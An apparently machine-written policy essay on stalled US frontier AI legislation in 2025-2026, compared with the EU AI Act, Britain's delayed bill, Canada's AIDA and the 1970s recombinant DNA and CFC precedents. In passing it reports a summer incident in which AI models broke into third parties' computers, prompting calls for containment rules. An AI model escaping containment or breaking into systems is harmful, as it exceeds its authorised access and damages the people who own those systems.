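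Republicans held 53 Senate seats and had no Democratic support for the moratorium, so they could lose only three of their own votes. After Marsha Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

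That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). But the negotiators left preemption out of the final bill.

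On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that tried to restrain the states without a new law. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with burdensome AI laws (Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants, and White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress (Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026)).

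The task force began work in January 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems among the laws the task force might challenge. But DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* questions whether the administration has the legal authority to withhold the broadband money or to win such cases.

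Illinois still enacted its frontier AI law seven months after the order. The order may have discouraged other states, though that would be hard to detect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* also describes direct political pressure on the states.

### One national standard or a federal floor?

Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so its developer shouldn't have to satisfy fifty regulators. They can also point out that California's law affects companies and customers in other states, whose voters had no say in it.

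If every state required its own yearly audit at $2 million each, a developer would pay $100 million a year for fifty audits that mostly checked the same things. That would be wasteful, even though it would be only 1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion. So far, though, the three state laws are similar and only Illinois requires audits, so this argument applies better to future laws than to existing ones.

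Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress didn't, and that a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than it has now. States can also learn from one another, as Illinois did when it added audits to the rules it borrowed. If Congress bars the states from acting and makes a mistake, nobody else can correct it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported preemption for most of 2026. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) proposes letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, so that the federal government isn't "a single point of failure." State enforcement would help if an administration neglected the law, but not if the standard itself was too weak.

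The alternative is a federal floor, a national minimum that states can exceed. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for a floor, along with binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. A floor lets states keep stricter laws, but it doesn't give companies the single set of rules they want. Compromise is difficult because each side would have to give up its main aim.

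### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal safety duties in exchange.

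The draft met opposition from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

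The Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the draft, published polls from the two sponsors' districts. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that 56% of respondents in Obernolte's district opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk," and 63% in Trahan's district were opposed when asked a similar question about their own state. The phrase "efforts to weaken" invites opposition, so these figures are weak evidence of respondents' views on preemption itself.

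Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier AI part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties in the bill. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and disclose serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. These thresholds would cover some heavy-spending startups that fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

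The top tier covered companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by a new Commerce Department official. The verifier would check whether the developer had kept its promises, as the Illinois audit does, and would also judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

Under the July bill's standard for adequacy, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this could be very permissive. A model expected to produce $20 billion in benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion.

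Under the bill, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

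The penalties were much higher than the states'. A developer that broke the transparency rules could owe $1 million per violation per day, and would reach the maximum Illinois fine after three days. Defying a suspension order could cost $10 million a day.

In exchange, states could not have imposed their own frontier rules on transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this restriction targeted. The July bill would have kept in place state laws that protect children and rules on how people use AI.

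The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

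In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after one of the summer's incidents, which involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The vote didn't happen, and the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*).

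### The Senate proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI models and bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The test results would help Congress design permanent oversight, and the bill would not override state laws. It would give the government a way to learn about dangerous models, but less power than the FRONTIER Act would to stop a model that failed its tests.

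Other members proposed narrower measures, including Senator John Kennedy's kill-switch bill. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, worked with a Republican on the Lieu-Moran shutdown bill. A working off switch would help in an emergency only if someone noticed the danger and was willing to use the switch. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, proposed banning superintelligence.

The talks between Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune produced the most ambitious Senate plan involving a party leader. The plan would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. This requirement resembles the duty of care in California's vetoed SB 1047. The government could also have blocked unsafe models, and companies could have challenged its decisions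 in federal court.

The Senate plan would have overridden state laws. The senators negotiating it disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The senators also had not settled how much power the government should have, and they never published a text of the plan.

### The drafts after the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027 and changed what they were willing to accept. On November 19, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would no longer override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not joined the bill by early December, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

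On the same day, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They published the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

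The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. Had it been law that summer, the owners of the computers that models broke into would probably have had a claim. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities and require human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

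Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week. It would require government approval before any release of an advanced model, much like the licensing system that Altman recommended in 2023.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could block them | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | Release barred if the developer refuses testing | Kept |
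| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, for limited periods | Mostly overridden |
| Cruz-Klobuchar talks (September) | Disputed | The government, subject to court review | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Private verifiers | The government | Stronger laws kept |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing approval | Stronger laws kept |
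| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws kept |

Private verifiers would be quicker to set up, since the government has few people who can evaluate frontier models. But private verifiers would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Illinois. Government evaluators would avoid that conflict, though they would need an administration that wanted them to do the job well.

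### Where each measure stopped

| Measure | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | In force for almost 15 months | Trump revoked it |
| Ten-year moratorium | Passed the House | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Preemption in the defense bill | Negotiations on the bill | Negotiators left it out |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Senate committee | No committee vote |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | House committee | No committee vote |
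| Lieu-Moran bill | The House | No floor vote |
| Kennedy and Warner bills | Requests for unanimous consent | One senator objected to each |
| Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Unpublished proposals | Disagreement, then delay until after the election |

The filibuster did not directly stop any of these measures. The moratorium failed when it needed only a simple majority, and no safety bill reached a vote on ending debate. The House has no filibuster, yet none of the eleven AI bills that cleared its committees that summer had reached the floor by mid-September. The Senate can also pass AI bills that few people oppose, such as one in January 2026 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them (Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026)).

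The 60-vote rule still had indirect effects. It forced Senate Republicans who wanted preemption to negotiate with Democrats, who wanted safety duties in return. House leaders may also have seen little point in spending time on bills that seemed likely to fail in the Senate.

Party leaders and committee chairs bear more of the responsibility. A committee can vote on a bill without 60 senators or the president's approval. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI that was due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. He then said no committee would act before the election. Some members blamed a lack of time, though leaders set the schedule. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed to unfinished work on election security and the budget (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

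Trump's influence is harder to measure. Although he could revoke an order on his own, he could not get preemption through a Congress his party controlled, even after publicly asking for it. His attack on AI safety fears in September probably made Republicans less willing to support a bill. But the Senate negotiators were already disagreeing three days earlier, so he was not the only obstacle.

Disagreement about state law divided both parties. Narrowing the FRONTIER Act's preemption helped it win Public Knowledge's support, but the version that didn't preempt stronger state laws had no Republican sponsor. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, so removing preemption doesn't rule out Republican support. Removing it could still lose a bill more Republican votes than it gains elsewhere.

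On balance, disagreement over preemption and testing best explains why no single bill had broad support by September. Members never voted on any of the bills because of choices made by leaders and committee chairs. A committee vote would have shown which objections were serious enough to defeat a bill, and might have led to amendments that addressed them.

### The position in December 2026

For now, federal policy on frontier safety relies largely on voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed the White House commitment, a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for the plan's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies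 are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to meet deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

These promises cover outside audits, which Biden's order did not require, and the companies may well keep them. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, so the promises have less legal force than Biden's reporting rule, which relied on the Defense Production Act.

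Any bill that has not become law by early January will die with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the committees and the floor, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to block a vote on a safety bill. But even if Senate Democrats all vote together, they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. An override would also take two-thirds of the House.

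Trump might sign a bill that overrode state laws, but many Democrats who support strict safety rules would oppose it. Republicans worried about the 2028 election might break with him, especially if another serious incident occurred.

Even a quick agreement would take a long time to have its full effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress enacted it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office.

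## Diluted, delayed and abandoned AI laws in Europe, Britain and Canada

AI laws in the European Union, Britain and Canada don't face a filibuster or presidential veto. Only the EU has put binding duties on frontier developers, although more actors can block a law there than in Britain or Canada. Britain's government promised a law but never introduced one, and a Canadian bill died in committee.

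### How the EU agreed on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. To become law, it needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the population. Negotiators for the Commission, Parliament and governments usually settle the text in private before the final votes.

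The original proposal regulated AI according to its use, such as sorting job applications, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by June 2023 Parliament wanted every developer of such models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts.

On November 10, 2023, talks broke down because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. In a joint paper that month, they proposed that developers publish descriptions of their models and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047 a year later. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

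France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral, a Paris startup in which he held shares, and publicly opposed strict rules. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had just raised a large sum from investors including Bosch and SAP. American companies had lobbied too. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations.

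This shows that companies had good access to the governments, but not that they changed the governments' minds. French and German leaders already wanted European competitors to the American companies. Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral, so a wish to protect one explains its position less well.

Negotiators reached a compromise on December 8 that placed light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those that pose "systemic risk." All 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024, and Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46. Everyone had a reason to finish before the European elections that June.

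### What the Act requires of frontier models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In December 2023, probably only one or two models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, had exceeded that threshold, so the compromise spared Mistral the heavier duties for a while. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, a power that California's legislature refused to give the state's attorney general.

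Developers above the threshold must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the maximum in Illinois.

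The heavier duties cover fewer developers than Parliament wanted in 2023. But the Commission's first draft had no such duties, so the Act became stricter on frontier AI between its introduction and enactment.

The EU also avoided the dispute over preemption that has divided the US Congress. A main purpose of EU legislation is to replace 27 sets of national rules with one, and this time the common rules imposed real duties.

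### How the code of practice changed

The Act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice explaining how developers could meet them. About a thousand participants contributed comments. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

In one of the clearest changes, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to an optional list, after the second had included it among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The final code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The requirement to assess catastrophic risks therefore outlasted the requirement to assess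 a harm that people already experience, which is the opposite of the usual American pattern.

The final code requires outside evaluation of a model with systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers send their safety reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this would help people assess or reduce the risks.

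Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had been invited to separate workshops with the drafters. The developers have to follow the code, which is a good reason to consult them but also a reason to give their critics the same access. The US government wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code anyway. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

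### The Digital Omnibus

In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It said lawmakers were unlikely to agree on the proposal. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed the withdrawal on pressure from industry.

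In early July, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On November 19, the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. France and Germany had also called for a delay.

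Parliament approved the AI part of the package on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the governments gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The dates below come mostly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
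|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
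| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus therefore did not change the main duties on frontier models. The rules it delayed mostly concern harms such as unfair hiring decisions, though they also cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards showing them how to comply. Europe's standards bodies had indeed missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Starting the high-risk rules on time would have left thousands of companies guessing how to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that companies and consultancies held more than half the seats on the committee writing the standards. That gives some reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that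 anyone slowed the work on purpose.

The Commission also wanted to cut costs and make European companies more competitive. The technology industry was pressing for the same goals, and the two campaign groups estimated that it spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying across all digital subjects. Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little for business. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real," because the demanding rules remain and the Commission has only gained time.

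The AI Act took three years to pass. The Omnibus needed approval from the same veto players but took only seven months, because of the August 2026 deadline. If lawmakers had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have applied then without standards, and few of them wanted that. Many veto players can act quickly when they all dislike what will happen otherwise.

The frontier duties may have survived partly because they fall on a handful of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect businesses in every member state. The frontier duties also didn't depend on the missing standards, because the code of practice was ready.

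### Britain's promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said the government would require these companies to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats and repeated the commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans.

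Labour was unusually free to keep this promise. It controlled the Commons, and by convention the House of Lords does not block a bill that the winning party promised in its manifesto. Voters also seemed in favor. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a UK AI regulator and 96% wanted audits of powerful systems. Support that high suggests the questions didn't mention any drawbacks, but the polling gives no sign that voters were the obstacle.

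By early December 2026, the government had not introduced the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it partly to avoid a clash with the Trump administration. Ministers then spent months fighting the Lords over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In March 2026 the AI minister said that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, did not need legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

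Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) says he scattered the department's work across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September ministers admitted no department was yet responsible for parts of that work. The reorganization can't have helped the bill, but it was already more than a year late.

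In the autumn, after the public warnings from Anthropic's staff, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also would not stop British companies from using a dangerous model trained abroad.

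Narayan sounded more willing to act in his speech on October 12, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The government said it would consider using an existing cybersecurity bill to address loss of control and the reporting of AI incidents, including near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Days later it proposed a new clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will gain some of the promised powers without a frontier AI law.

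The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identified ten gaps in Britain's oversight of frontier AI, including the lack of any legal right to examine models, duty to report incidents or power to stop a release. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, and the committee warned that this does not guarantee access to a model before release.

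On November 30, Burnham told senior members of Parliament that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies (Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)). The compact would call for independent checks on developers and prompt incident reports, neither of which British law requires.

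The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest explanation on December 6, when he said that a domestic law would not make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). His main worry was that a law might make Britain lose access to the best American models, which he said would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

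Reynolds has a point. Suppose a British law would prevent $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so a minister who counts only harm to Britain would value the law at about $80 million. If American companies responded by releasing their models later in Britain, and this cost the economy 0.01% of its output, Britain would lose more than $300 million. Meta has already withheld some of its models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules there. Early access also matters for safety. AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos models early, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

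But Reynolds's argument applies mainly to strict rules that only Britain imposes. Britain could copy duties that developers already have in the EU or California, such as reporting incidents, at little extra cost to them. Britain seems unlikely to lose access to models over such a reporting rule.

Britain's case shows that removing gridlock is not enough. This is consistent with veto player theory, which predicts when governments can change the law, not whether they will want to. Britain, like the United States, acted on visible harms first. While the frontier bill was delayed, the government banned AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented and announced a ban on social media for children under 16.

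### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, only 14 months after the Commission proposed the EU's law. The bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using such a system if it created a serious risk of imminent harm. Penalties for the worst offenses could have reached 5% of worldwide revenue.

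The act was poorly drafted. It left later regulations to define which systems were high-impact. A commissioner inside the industry ministry, which also promotes AI, would have helped enforce it. The government held little public consultation beforehand, and most of its many meetings afterward were with businesses. It also put the act in the same bill as a long reform of privacy law, so a dispute over one could hold up the other.

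In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed major amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments answered some of the criticism, but they left the House of Commons committee with almost a new bill to study. In 2024 the committee stalled on the bill's privacy part. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. He also prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill.

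Prorogation killed the bill, which would probably have died later in 2025 anyway. The committee had not reached the AI part after two and a half years, the Liberals lacked a majority, and the opposition was tying up the Commons in autumn 2024. Canada also had to hold an election by October 2025.

Trudeau's party won the election under Mark Carney, who appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he would not bring back the old bill unchanged. He noted that the United States and China had little interest in such rules. Reynolds made a similar point in Britain the following year. Canada kept a voluntary code for developers and an AI safety institute, which it had founded in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

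### Comparing the causes

| Possible cause | European Union | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto players | Won concessions but didn't stop the Act | Few | No government majority |
| Fear of losing investment or access to models | Helped delay the high-risk rules | Main reason ministers gave | Clear after the bill died |
| Pressure from Washington | Documented, with no visible effect on frontier duties | Reported as a reason for delay | Little sign before the bill died |
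| Industry influence | Well documented | Alleged by campaigners | Better access than critics had |
| Poor drafting | Standards not ready | No published bill | Serious |
| Electoral calendar | Hastened the Act | A change of leader, but late | Ended the bill |

Fear of losing investment or access is the only obstacle that clearly appears in Europe, Britain and Canada alike, and it is closely tied to pressure from Washington. A government that depends on American models and investment may give way before anyone threatens it. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain as part of an agreement between the two governments. Three months later Washington suspended the agreement, reportedly over trade complaints that included Britain's tax on digital services. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks because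 of it. Neither dispute was about AI safety, but ministers in both countries could see that a fight over technology rules might put investment or trade with the United States at risk.

The EU was better placed to resist because its economy is about five times the size of Britain's, and few companies can afford to leave its market. It had also finished its frontier rules before Trump returned to office, so keeping them required no new vote. A British or Canadian minister would have had to start a dispute with Washington to get the same rules.

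Industry influence is harder to separate from these fears. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says companies lobby governments to stall regulation by claiming it would crush innovation (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). Ministers in all three places have made similar arguments about growth, but they could have reached that view without lobbying.

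## When democracies acted before a catastrophe

British and Canadian ministers decided that binding rules on frontier AI would cost too much. Other governments have acted on a danger before it killed many people, sometimes at a cost to industry. The best-documented cases are the American rules on genetic engineering in the 1970s and the international limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In both, government agencies took the first steps under powers they already had.

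### Scientists ask for a pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

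In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One involved animal tumor viruses, and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the recombinant DNA technique and had much to lose from a pause. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed," according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

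The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier work would need a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

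The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and banned several kinds of experiment. NIH could enforce the guidelines without a new law by withholding grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

The public was less reassured than the scientists had expected. Time reported that newspapers that had barely mentioned the subject ran alarming stories after Asilomar, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law article, Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private.

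In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to stop recombinant DNA research in 1976, when Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend P3 work while an eight-member citizens' board studied it. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and let the research resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time. The rules applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. They didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories there a few years later.

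Cambridge's citizens' board deliberated for months, and this improved the decision. Its members heard from scientists on both sides and rejected both a ban and the view that the city should not intervene.

### Why Congress passed no law in 1977

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, most of which would have extended the NIH guidelines to companies. Few members questioned the safety standards themselves. The debate was about who should enforce the standards, how much paperwork to require and whether cities could set stricter rules. Kennedy wanted a national commission like the one that regulated atomic energy.

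By then many scientists thought they had exaggerated the danger. New experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become dangerous. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, who had helped write the guidelines, circulated a letter arguing for looser ones. In June, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which also opposed it.

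Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it that summer, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local laws like Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university withdrew its support for a House bill by Paul Rogers after an amendment softened its language on federal standards. Harley Staggers, a senior colleague of Rogers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Kennedy put off action in September 1977, and the legislation later died in a House committee. Xconomy attributes this partly to animosity between the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee handling the bill.

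Congress never made NIH's guidelines for recombinant DNA research binding on companies, and the gap for privately funded laboratories remains. The omission seemed harmless because the feared accidents never happened and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. But the new evidence supported looser rules for everyone. It gave no reason to exempt companies, whose bacteria were no safer than a university's. Congress could have applied the guidelines to companies and let an agency relax them as scientists learned more.

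Berg did not regret raising the alarm. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he said in a March 1977 interview quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*.

### Ozone and the ban on spray cans

Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because the chemicals are stable and don't burn. Molina and Rowland realized that this stability would let CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

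Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could easily replace the CFCs with pumps or other propellants, which were often cheaper, and some companies switched before the government required it. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

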